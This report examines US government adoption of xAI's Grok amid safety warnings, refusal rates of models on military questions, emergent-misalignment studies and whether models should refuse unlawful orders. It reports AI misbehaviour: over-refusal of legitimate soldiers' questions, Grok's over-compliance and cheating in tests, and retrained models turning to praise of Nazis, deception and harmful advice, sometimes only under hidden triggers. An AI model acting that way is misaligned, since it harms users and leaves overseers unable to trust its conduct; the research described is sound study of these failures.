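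Two people told Wired they believed the July posts were the reason. The GSA never confirmed this, and said that a model's absence wasn't a final decision. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* found an xAI service agreement marked as approved by the GSA on 26 June, so the purchase had probably progressed somewhat before it stalled.

The GSA was also testing Grok. Zach Whitman, its chief AI officer, described the method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. His team ran each model without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation), then with an ordinary one, then with a "negative" one. This was a good test of xAI's explanation. If Grok misbehaved only with bad instructions, the instructions were probably at fault, but if it also misbehaved with none, the problem was in the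 model.

In late August, before the GSA had announced any result, Josh Gruenbaum, who ran its purchasing arm, emailed staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". The schedule is the government's purchasing list, and "WH" presumably meant the White House. By the end of the following week agencies could buy Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*, which drew on emails Wired had obtained.

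About four weeks later, on 25 September, the GSA announced that agencies could use Grok for 42 cents each until March 2027. An official told FedScoop that the safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for bias and tried to reproduce the reported faults (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*). The agency's data office then approved Grok 4 for use within the safety team's guidelines. FedScoop reported no test scores, and Grok was still not on USAi, the GSA's platform for trying models.

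### Approval for classified work

On 22 December 2025 the Pentagon agreed with xAI to put Grok on GenAI.mil in early 2026. The Department of War's announcement, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, also promised users "real-time global insights" from X. In January Hegseth said Grok would go live later that month.

xAI began by signing a deal to let the military use Grok in classified systems. The deal was in place by 23 February, a defence official confirmed in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was refusing. Until then Claude had been the only model available in those systems, and defence officials admitted that replacing it would be very difficult. Hegseth was due to meet Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February.

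Four days later, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that officials in several agencies had warned about Grok before the Pentagon's decision. The table lists the reviews it described, along with the GSA's more favourable finding of September 2025.

| Review | Reported finding | Basis for the report |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency, November 2024 | Security concerns that other models, including Claude, didn't raise | Unnamed people familiar with a classified review |
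| CDAO, under President Biden | Training data hard to trace, weak guardrails, too little red-teaming by xAI | Unnamed people familiar with the office's decision not to pursue Grok |
| GSA safety team, by September 2025 | Grok 4 usable within the team's guidelines | An unnamed GSA official |
| Pentagon responsible AI team, by February 2026 | Safety problems, and doubts about fit with government ethics and standards | Unnamed people, describing internal memos |
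| GSA team studying AI, by February 2026 | A broad tendency toward "unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" | A written report that the Journal quotes |
| Government reviewers, shortly before February 2026 | More susceptible to data poisoning than other models | Unnamed people who had reviewed Grok |

Over-compliance, where a model is too ready to do what someone asks even when the request is harmful, is the best supported of these faults. The GSA team wrote that Grok's safety failures weren't limited to unusual cases, and the Journal quotes the report directly. Gruenbaum responded on the record without disputing the report. He said that the agency had rigorously evaluated Grok, followed its procedures and would "keep it on schedule". Musk also attributed the July posts to the model being too eager to please.

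In a headquarters, an over-compliant model might help an officer with a plainly unlawful order or follow an instruction that an enemy had hidden in a captured document. How serious these risks are depends on what the GSA team meant by "unguarded configurations", presumably versions of Grok running without extra instructions or filters. A version with those safeguards could behave much better.

The data poisoning claim is harder to assess, because the Journal's sources didn't explain how the reviewers had tested Grok or how much worse it did than its rivals. Attackers poison a model by putting false or manipulated material into the data it learns from. For example, a hostile state might flood a website with invented reports about a port's defences, hoping that a model would later repeat them to a planner. Grok could be unusually exposed because Musk had asked X users to help train it, and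 some responded with conspiracy theories, according to Warren's office. The promised feed from X would add a related risk, since Grok could pick up false posts while answering a question.

The National Security Agency's finding comes from the body best qualified to judge, but outsiders know almost nothing about it. The agency's review took place before xAI released Grok 3 or Grok 4, so it may have little bearing on the model that the Pentagon approved. The Biden-era objections are similarly old, but some concern xAI's habits, such as how hard it tried to break its own model, which a new version doesn't automatically change.

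None of these reviews is public, so nobody outside government can tell how often Grok failed or whether a rival would have passed. People who leak a warning also tend to be those who lost the argument. Still, it would be surprising if this many separate teams had all invented or imagined a problem. (Later accounts by Warren and by the advocacy group Public Citizen add little to the evidence, because they rely on the Journal's reporting.)

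The Journal's sources also said officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A model that readily complies may be better at this than one that keeps objecting to its role.

### The answers from xAI and the Pentagon

xAI didn't respond to the Journal. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, called it one of "America's national champion frontier AI companies" and said the department looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil very soon. In the statement that the Journal printed, he didn't address the warnings.

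Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had left two weeks earlier. His team had sent memos about Grok up the chain of command, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that he resigned partly because safety had become an afterthought. Johnson only pointed reporters to a post in which he praised his team for delivering in "impossible situations", so this account of why he left is second-hand.

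On 15 March Warren sent Hegseth ten questions, with answers due by the 30th (Warren, 2026). She asked for the agreement with xAI, a summary of each concern that the GSA and the National Security Agency had raised, and an explanation of how the department had dealt with each one. She also asked what would stop Grok from leaking secrets or contributing to mistaken targeting decisions. (Search engines had exposed hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations the year before.) Her last question was whether the department had put Grok through any test and evaluation, which she said was typical of its other purchases.

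Hegseth doesn't appear to have answered publicly. He may have replied to her privately, since the department says it writes to members directly, and some of the answers may be classified. The most important fact about Grok's vetting is therefore still missing, which is whether the Pentagon tested it thoroughly in private or hardly at all.

Warren's comparison with other purchases also makes the Pentagon's procedures look better than they were. The operational test office had left generative AI out of its manual, so Grok could have skipped detailed operational testing without anyone breaking its rules. Heidy Khlaaf argued in 2025 that the models of all four labs with Pentagon awards, not just Grok, would probably fall short of the usual defence thresholds for critical military work, as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

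### Arrival on GenAI.mil

Grok joined GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, seven months later than Hegseth had promised. By then it already had a place on the classified networks through SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. (Axios had written in February that Grok was available in the military's unclassified systems, which may have referred to smaller projects elsewhere.)

The new service is called Starshield AI's Grok for Government. In its launch announcement, the Department of War recommended it for tasks such as market research and managing supplies, and said it would help with "eliminating vendor lock". The department stated that Grok was cleared for sensitive unclassified data but didn't mention any test of its behaviour. It also didn't mention the feed from X that the Pentagon had advertised in December. Officials may have dropped the feed for safety reasons, or not thought it worth mentioning.

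The seven-month delay seems more likely to have come from something that affected both Grok and ChatGPT, such as the paperwork for the data clearance, than from reviewers holding Grok back until xAI fixed a safety problem. ChatGPT arrived on the same day as Grok, and the Pentagon had said in December that both would soon follow Gemini.

Federal employees had shown little interest in Grok before the launch. Satter and Alper of Reuters found more than 400 entries that named a vendor in the government's inventory of AI uses for 2025. OpenAI's models accounted for 234 of them, Google's for 33, Claude for 26 and Grok for three. The comparison is a little unfair to Grok, because agencies could buy it at the 42-cent price only for about the last three months of that year. The inventory also leaves out the Pentagon.

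As of May, many Pentagon staff preferred other companies' tools, according to Satter and Alper's only source on the department. Engineers at DARPA, its research agency, reportedly used Gemini and Claude but generally not Grok, because it was "just not the best model out there". Emil Michael's remark in September about Grok's speed on Maven is weak evidence against this, because speed is different from accuracy and he was promoting the department's new suppliers. The 1.7 million GenAI.mil users cited in the launch announcement had joined before Grok was added, so that figure doesn't measure Grok's popularity.

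Low use limits the harm a faulty model can do in an office, but much less so on a classified network, where a handful of people might rely on one answer.

### Why the warnings didn't stop approval

The Pentagon went ahead with Grok after reviewers reported faults. Whether this was reckless depends on what officials knew that the public doesn't, and there are several reasonable explanations besides indifference to safety.

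The Pentagon may have bought a safer Grok than the one on X. If xAI's account of the July posts is right, the instructions that caused them belonged to the public bot, and a government version needn't contain them. The GSA's clearance of Grok 4 in September 2025 is consistent with this. The agency's later report of unsafe compliance could also be consistent, since a model may behave acceptably with safeguards and badly without them. But then safety depends on the safeguards, and nobody has described those on the Pentagon's version. The ten House members' question about who can change that version also remains open. An accidental update like the one xAI described illustrates why NSPM-11 bans unapproved changes.

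xAI may also have fixed the faults. Six months passed between the Journal's report and the GenAI.mil launch, which is a long time in the development of a frontier model. This would help to justify the launch on GenAI.mil but not the classified agreement in February, because the Journal's sources were describing recent tests at that point. xAI's record on fixing things is mixed as well. The January after the antisemitic posts, Grok's image tools caused a new scandal. Researchers estimated that they had produced more than three million sexual images, over 23,000 of them of children, according to press reports that Warren cites. Musk's response was to limit the tools to paying customers. And in December 2026, Gray Swan found that Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its test runs, although cheating is a different fault and the Pentagon may use another version.

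The Pentagon's need for another supplier probably best explains the timing. In February 2026 it had one frontier model on its classified networks and was threatening to remove it. xAI was willing to sign, while Google and OpenAI were still negotiating. The Pentagon could reasonably accept a weaker model as a reserve, since it might otherwise have had none. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at CSIS, told the Journal that Grok and Claude weren't "peers in performance", so officials must have known they were giving something up. That need doesn't explain the original award, however, because in July 2025 the department had three other labs on the list and no public quarrel with any of them.

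Critics suspect political influence, and the strongest evidence for it comes from the civilian purchase. Gruenbaum's email attributes an urgent request to the White House when the GSA hadn't announced the results of its safety tests. Musk's cost-cutting team had also told Homeland Security officials to use Grok before the department approved it, according to Satter and Alper. The only evidence of influence on the Pentagon's award is the former official's remark and Musk's recent work in government. A simple favour is less likely because Musk and President Trump had fallen out publicly in June, a month before the award, and xAI's award had the same ceiling as its rivals'. Influence at the Pentagon is possible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

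Some reviewers kept Grok out. In February 2026, GSA officials received orders to put xAI's logo on USAi, but the platform still didn't offer Grok, largely because of safety concerns. Veterans Affairs turned down a Grok product in April because it hadn't met the department's requirements, according to one person familiar with the bid. Under President Biden, the CDAO had declined to pursue Grok. In each case, the office that had doubts could apparently act on them. Johnson's team, with three of its ten posts filled, could only send memos to superiors who wanted Grok deployed.

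## What lower refusal rates do to a model

Reviewers faulted Grok for complying too readily. But EdgeRunner AI, which builds language models for the armed forces, complains that most frontier models refuse questions that soldiers need to ask.

Labs train their models mainly for the public, so the models may refuse legitimate questions from soldiers. A sergeant whose convoy will use a road in the morning might ask how insurgents hide bombs beside it, but so might someone who wants to plant one. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) accepts that suspicion of such requests can make sense for everyday consumer use. A model that treats secret markings as a sign of a leak may also turn away an analyst who is cleared to read the document.

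### Rates on questions written by veterans

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measures refusals in 31 public models using 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without help from AI. The lead question writer had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. Each question had to be realistic, common and likely to trigger a refusal. The researchers searched the models' answers for phrases such as "I can't" and had another model sort the flagged answers into refusals, vague or evasive answers, and honest admissions of ignorance.

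| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded or left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 14.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% | 1.3% |

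The two Grok rows show that a company can have more than one refusal rate. Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often when it reasoned before answering.

These rates are much higher than a headquarters would see in a normal week, because the veterans chose questions they expected models to refuse. All the researchers work for EdgeRunner, which gains if buyers think general-purpose models are unsuitable. They also haven't released the veterans' questions, so outsiders can't check that every one deserved an answer. But the study also reports a result unfavourable to EdgeRunner, whose military tuning of its own 20B model didn't reduce refusals. The model answered only 3.0 per cent of the questions, the same as the OpenAI model it was built on.

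FitzGerald and colleagues then altered that model to refuse less. One version answered 69.5 per cent of the questions, and its scores on other military tasks fell by 2 per cent on average. Another answered 93.1 per cent, but its military scores fell by 14 per cent and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 17 per cent. The second version could easily be the worse choice by the Pentagon's standard of reliability, because an officer can see a refusal but may not notice a wrong answer.

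The researchers conclude that a military model should be trained without the safety examples that cause these refusals. They want it to keep many other safety behaviours and lose only those that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission. Removing only those behaviours would be difficult for a lab and may not be possible.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about Claude Gov

When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, it said they "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and had gone through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. The company repeated the statement about refusals in its March 2026 complaint against the government, according to PPC Land. Sriram, summarising the same lawsuit, reports that Anthropic had loosened many of its standard restrictions for national security work.

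Anthropic hasn't said how much less Claude Gov refuses, or how it achieved this. It publishes summaries of safety tests for its public models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, but doesn't appear to have published any for Claude Gov. Its government customers may have seen the results. Everyone else can learn little from the phrase "the same testing", because two models can get different scores on the same test. Public accounts of OpenAI's and Google's classified work contain very little about how often their models refuse.

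How a lab reduces refusals matters because retraining a model may change more than the lab intended, while switching off a filter outside the model leaves the model itself unchanged. Some of the blank answers in the veterans' test probably came from such filters.

### Topics, acts and goals

People often use "refusal" and "safety" without distinguishing three things. A model may refuse a topic, such as explosives. It may discuss the topic but refuse an act, such as planning the murder of prisoners or helping to release a plague. And it may have sound goals, which show in what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. If an army used a model at a prisoner-of-war camp, the model's willingness to explain how interrogators in past wars broke the law would not prevent it from refusing to plan a beating or admitting that its translation of an interview was poor.

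The best evidence that a model can lack refusals without having bad goals comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). The paper studied a version of GPT-4o that the company had never trained to refuse harmful requests and had rewarded for answering everything. On 44 prompts meant to bring out malice, the model scored 7 per cent for misalignment. Its bad answers were confined to a few kinds, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the researchers found no general hostility. The model would still be dangerous to release to the public.

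A model can also start refusing more often while behaving worse. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets, most of them full of bad answers, and measured refusals separately from eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. After training, two of Google's Gemma 3 models refused slightly more often on average but behaved clearly worse. A buyer who treated a high refusal rate as evidence of good behaviour would have misjudged both models.

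Topics and acts are harder to separate. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to stop refusing in a single area, then checked how often the models refused in others. "Safety" in the table is a broad category of harmful requests.

| Model | Cybersecurity refusals | Safety refusals | Bias refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
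| Mistral, original | 67% | 94% | 96.5% |
| Mistral, cybersecurity refusals reduced | 6% | 64% | 94.5% |
| Mistral, safety refusals reduced | 10% | 36.6% | 39.5% |
| Qwen, original | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen, cybersecurity refusals reduced | 10% | 91% | 94.5% |
| Qwen, safety refusals reduced | 13% | 18.3% | 62% |

Reducing safety refusals damaged nearly everything else, whereas reducing refusals about cybersecurity did fairly limited damage elsewhere, though Mistral also lost almost a third of its safety refusals. The cybersecurity change didn't give customers what they usually want, which is fewer refusals of harmless requests. Mistral still refused 44.5 per cent of a set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, slightly more than before.

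When Mushtaq and colleagues added examples of proper refusals from the other areas, Mistral's cybersecurity refusals recovered completely after the safety change, but its bias refusals recovered only to 56.5 per cent. (The title calls these losses "misalignment", but the study measured refusals and didn't test the models' goals.)

EdgeRunner's data show a similar risk. A barely altered version of its model refused 95 per cent of a separate set of harmful requests that had nothing to do with the military. The version that answered 69.5 per cent of the veterans' questions refused 57 per cent of those requests, and the version that answered 93.1 per cent refused only 10 per cent. The researchers hadn't tried to confine the change to military topics, so a more careful lab might do better. But a customer who asks only for a lower refusal rate could get a model that also refuses far fewer harmful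 requests unrelated to the military.

### When narrow training spreads

More alarmingly, retraining could damage a model's goals. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Even in conversations unrelated to code, the model then began to praise Nazis, give dangerous medical advice and talk of eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

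The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the team had picked because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6 per cent, which is still remarkable for a model whose only extra training was in writing bad code.

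Other kinds of bad training have the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on the wrong car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice in the same fields didn't have this effect. The version of GPT-4o without safety training responded to training on wrong advice much as the ordinary version did, so a habit of refusing gave little protection.

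Schreiber and Goldstein warn that if a defence ministry trains a model to avoid excessive refusals, it could accidentally produce one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. But they didn't test this. Their models learned to write insecure code, which is a harmful act the user didn't ask for, whereas a model that answers a medic's question about blast injuries is doing what it should.

Their experiments also suggest that the effect is less general than early reports implied. It appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In five of seven affected runs, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early, when the model had already learned at least 90 per cent of the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They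 tried several training schedules, and none taught the model the narrow task as well while leaving broad alignment clearly better. Both results could be right if most of the misalignment develops while the model learns the last few per cent of the task.

Domingues and colleagues found that average scores varied widely between models, from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour. The scores had no clear link to model size, but all eight models were smaller than the two that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently affected. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, and Qwen's design may have protected it from the effects of this kind of training. The researchers also found that the eight questions from 2025 can miss real changes. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those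 questions but made the models noticeably more discriminatory.

Small details can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but the effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again.

### Why lawful military training may be different

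One of the original control experiments suggests that a lawful purpose makes a big difference. Betley's team kept the insecure code but had users ask for it openly, for a legitimate reason such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not seem misaligned. The usual explanation is that a model learns something about what kind of assistant would give such answers, and helping a teacher doesn't imply malice the way secretly sabotaging a customer's program does. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for models that learned to cheat their graders. Those that cheated after being told it was acceptable were about as well aligned in other respects as models that had never learned to cheat.

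Lawful military training looks much more like the good controls than like the harmful datasets. The answers would be correct, the user would have a proper reason for asking, and nobody except perhaps an enemy would be deceived. The reading material may not be very dangerous either. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training models on human-written documents about villains and domination didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training them on invented conversations based on the same content did. A lab might therefore worry less about field manuals and war histories than about thousands of invented conversations in which an assistant agrees to anything.

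But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) found a problem with the reassuring control. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the same openly requested insecure code, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they worded the questions to resemble the training requests, with a mention of a class and a note about legitimate purposes, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. In GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3 per cent, so the effect varies a lot even between models from one company.

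Mixing in good data can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths ordinary helpful conversation. The model seemed well aligned until they asked it to format its answers as computer code, and then 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Further training on 10,000 good conversations worked much better, reducing misalignment to 0.41 per cent, even with the code format, in a model first trained only on insecure code. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five safeguards and found that mixing in general examples gave the best overall results, as long as the examples were carefully selected.

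In a military model, this pattern means that if training did damage the model's goals, the damage might appear only when a request looked like military traffic. The model could pass every public safety test and misbehave mainly in a headquarters, where few outside researchers could see it.

### An experiment that would settle much of this

No published study seems to have trained a frontier model to answer lawful military questions and then checked its goals. A lab could run this experiment with unclassified questions. It would train four copies of one large model and repeat each copy's training several times, because Schreiber and Goldstein found three models in which misalignment appeared in one training run but not the other.

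| Copy | Extra training | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct answers to civilian questions | The effect of any extra training |
| B | Correct answers to lawful military questions, with the user's role and purpose | The effect of lawful military training |
| C | The same answers, without the role or purpose | Whether the stated purpose protects the model |
| D | The same as B, plus obedience to unlawful orders | Whether teaching total compliance spreads |

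The lab would then test each copy with lawful military questions, clearly unlawful or catastrophic requests, and a broad test of behaviour like the one Domingues and colleagues built. It would need to give every prompt twice, once in ordinary language and once in the style of military messages. To rule out a misalignment rate of 0.41 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, it would need about 730 answers in each style with no sign of misalignment, assuming the answers were independent.

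If copy B behaved as well as copy A in both styles, there would be much less reason to fear that lawful military training corrupts a model. If only copy D got worse, the wording of the Pentagon's requirements would matter a great deal, because "answer every lawful question" would be safe and "never refuse" wouldn't. The worst result would be for copy B to behave well in ordinary language but badly in military language.

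The test of unlawful requests would need the most new work. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) objects that the safety tests labs use to decide whether to release a model leave out international law and military decision support. (Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team.) *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) makes some progress by proposing to score models in simulated conflicts on measures that include how often they choose civilian targets. A model could score well on these measures and still obey a direct order to attack a village, so testers would have to give such orders too.

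### Should a model refuse an unlawful order?

Soldiers must normally obey orders, but they must refuse one that is manifestly unlawful, meaning that any person of ordinary sense would recognise it as a crime. An article in the Deccan Herald contrasts a pilot ordered to drop a bomb with a platoon leader ordered to shoot a prisoner. The pilot can't investigate the target and should generally trust the order, whereas the platoon leader can see everything that matters and should refuse. When Lieutenant William Calley was tried over the massacre of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, he argued that he had been following orders, but the court martial convicted him of murder.

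The case for expecting a model to refuse some orders is that it may replace people who could have refused them. At My Lai, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed several times to protect villagers and confronted Calley. War on the Rocks points out that the aircraft overhead in a future war will probably be a drone, and asks whether it could do what Thompson did. The argument applies at least as well to office work. An officer who wanted to know which journalists were talking to Congress would once have needed a roomful of analysts, any of whom might have refused or told someone, but could do it alone with an obedient model.

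Such a rule would also leave the Pentagon with most of what it says it wants. A model that refused only manifestly unlawful orders would still be available for any lawful use, and companies would gain no veto. The Pentagon would lose more under a broader standard. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, consider robots that might also refuse orders that broke the rules of engagement or merely seemed immoral. Reasonable officers often disagree about morality, and a commander couldn't plan around a machine that refused orders based on its own moral judgments.

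Models can recognise at least some unlawful orders. Wilkins reports in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI* that, in the week GenAI.mil opened, its chatbot called an order to kill two survivors of a boat strike "unambiguously illegal". But the chatbot was judging a situation that someone had described to it, which is much easier than noticing a crime inside a long task or refusing to continue with it.

The main practical objection to relying on a model to refuse unlawful orders is that it usually has less information than the platoon leader and often less than the pilot. It may receive only a set of coordinates and a request for a flight path, with nothing to show whether the building is a barracks or a school. Like a filter, it could also miss a crime that someone had split into requests that each look innocent. An enemy could also make it refuse a lawful order by planting false evidence that the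 target was a hospital.

Another question is who would write the rule. The Wire finds it alarming that corporate safety teams are making choices about permissible force that used to belong to states negotiating treaties. This objection is strong when a company invents its own limits, but weaker when it trains a model to follow a rule that already binds every soldier. Even then, someone has to choose the training examples, which military lawyers could write and Congress could inspect.

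Responsibility is harder to transfer. A court martial can punish a soldier for obeying a criminal order or for refusing a lawful one, but it can't punish a model. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that soldiers who approve a model's target list without thinking may themselves break international law. A model that sometimes refused could make this worse if officers began to assume that any order it didn't refuse was legal.

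Whether a model should be able to refuse depends on the job. In planning or intelligence work, a model could decline, give its reason and send the request to a military lawyer. A mistaken refusal would lose the unit some time, but people could still do the work themselves. A defensive weapon with only seconds to stop a missile is a poor place for software to make legal judgements, and commanders would do better to settle the lawful limits before switching it on.

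None of this would stop a government determined to break the law. Another Tech Policy Press article argues that governments can override companies that object to how the state uses their technology. A department that controlled a model could train away the model's refusals, although it would need engineers to do the work, and they could refuse.

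## Whether military requirements would reach the models everyone uses

Both the hope that military testing will make AI safer and the fear that military money will distort safety practice assume that the Pentagon's demands change how a lab builds models in general. That could happen through shared models, training methods, staff, company policies or revenue. Without such a link, people who use a lab's public model might never notice if the lab trained the refusals out of a model it sells only to the Pentagon, and they would gain nothing from a repair made only to that model.

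### How a demand could spread inside a lab

Labs usually build several products on one base model, which is produced by the first and most expensive stage of training. Suppose Army testers find that a model confuses units with similar names. Correcting this in the base model would improve every product built on it, but the lab could instead give the Army's copy some extra training on military reports, which would help only the Army.

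The second approach is cheaper, and the Pentagon already gets its own editions of commercial AI tools. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, calls the new tools ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. The separate names don't prove that the underlying models differ, since a government edition may be the public model on more secure servers.

The Pentagon has at least once sought a model different from the public one. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, in which the Pentagon asks for a special version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Either way, OpenAI could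 have met the request without changing the public ChatGPT.

Training methods spread more easily than models. A defence against instructions hidden in captured documents would also work against instructions hidden in a bank's emails, and the lab wouldn't have to copy any military data to reuse it. Sharing a method is harder when it depends on classified examples, because the engineers who developed it might not be allowed to explain to their colleagues why it works.

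Company staff could also carry lessons back from the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an amended OpenAI contract provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. All four of the 2025 agreements also provide for information to pass in both directions. An engineer who has watched a tired officer accept a bad summary may design a better warning for all users. But the Pentagon also has much to learn from the labs. Jack Shanahan, who ran an earlier Pentagon AI office, told DefenseScoop that the department should say openly that it is working with the four companies to understand their testing and red-teaming. If the Pentagon is mostly learning from the labs, military standards may not spread to the models everyone uses.

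Company-wide policies have already changed. OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and Google dropped its ban on some weapons and surveillance work in 2025. Both changes came before the July 2025 awards, so the contracts can't have required them, though the prospect of such work may have encouraged them. Changing a usage policy doesn't retrain a model, and a student using ChatGPT for homework would see no difference.

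### How much the Pentagon pays

The Pentagon appears from public figures to supply far less than half of a lab's income, a share that could probably get a customer its way on most things. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The table compares this with the ceiling on the 2025 contracts and with estimates that Anthropic's executives gave a court in March 2026, as reported in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (The Standard, 2026).

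| Source of income | Per quarter | Share of $17 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million ceiling, spread over two years | $25 million | 0.15% |
| $200 million ceiling, spent in one year | $50 million | 0.29% |
| Anthropic's existing and expected Pentagon contracts, at $150 million a year | $37.5 million | 0.22% |
| Anthropic's expected public-sector business, at $500 million a year | $125 million | 0.74% |

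At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million in about 26 hours. The comparison is hypothetical because the Pentagon had excluded the company by then. The executives also gave the last two figures as minimums. A contract ceiling doesn't guarantee any spending, and Breaking Defense reported at the time of the award that the Pentagon had committed just under $2 million to OpenAI.

The newer agreements for classified networks may be worth much more, but the Office of Senator Warren complains that the Pentagon released virtually no contract details. The Pentagon could certainly afford to be an important customer. Supplying a tenth of the revenue of one lab on Anthropic's scale would take about $6.8 billion a year, roughly 0.6 per cent of the defence budget that the Senate committee recommended for 2027.

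Federal agencies haven't spent much on chatbots so far. In August 2025 OpenAI offered them ChatGPT for $1 per agency, according to GSA (2025). A company that charges so little has goals other than this year's revenue, which may include later contracts, influence in Washington or a reputation for handling sensitive work. A customer can use those goals as leverage even if it pays very little.

The Pentagon can also frighten a lab's other customers. Anthropic told the court it could lose billions of dollars in 2026, many times the value of its Pentagon contracts. Its chief commercial officer said more than 100 business customers had asked about the consequences of being associated with the company. One financial technology firm halved a $10 million contract. Anthropic maintained that the designation could legally restrict only Claude's direct use in Pentagon contracts, but cautious customers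 may not wait for the courts to decide.

The executives who made these forecasts wanted a court to act quickly, and judges then blocked part of what they feared. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). So a frontier lab can lose the Pentagon as a customer and still grow extremely fast, though this doesn't show that it could survive a boycott by every defence contractor.

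The government can affect public models without buying anything, and no procurement clause has affected them as visibly as one Commerce Department restriction. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was taking its two newest models offline because the department had barred foreign nationals from using them.

### A missile that improved everyone's transistors

Military buyers have changed civilian technology before. A well-known example is the Minuteman, a nuclear missile that the US Air Force began deploying in 1962. Its guidance system had to run continuously in a silo so that the missile could launch at very short notice. The first version's computer had about 1,500 transistors. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given month, and any failure stopped the computer, the computer would have had a 14 per cent chance of stopping that month. Autonetics, which built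 the guidance system, therefore demanded parts that failed much less often than ordinary ones.

Fairchild Semiconductor, a young Californian company, was one of its suppliers. Loose particles inside the cases of Fairchild's transistors could cause short circuits. Jean Hoerni, one of Fairchild's founders, solved this with the planar process, which leaves a protective layer of oxide over the sensitive parts of the silicon. Christophe Lécuyer's history *Making Silicon Valley* (2006) connects this work to the pressure from Autonetics. Hoerni had written down the basic idea in 1957, so the missile didn't inspire the process, but the missile did give Fairchild a strong reason to make the process work.

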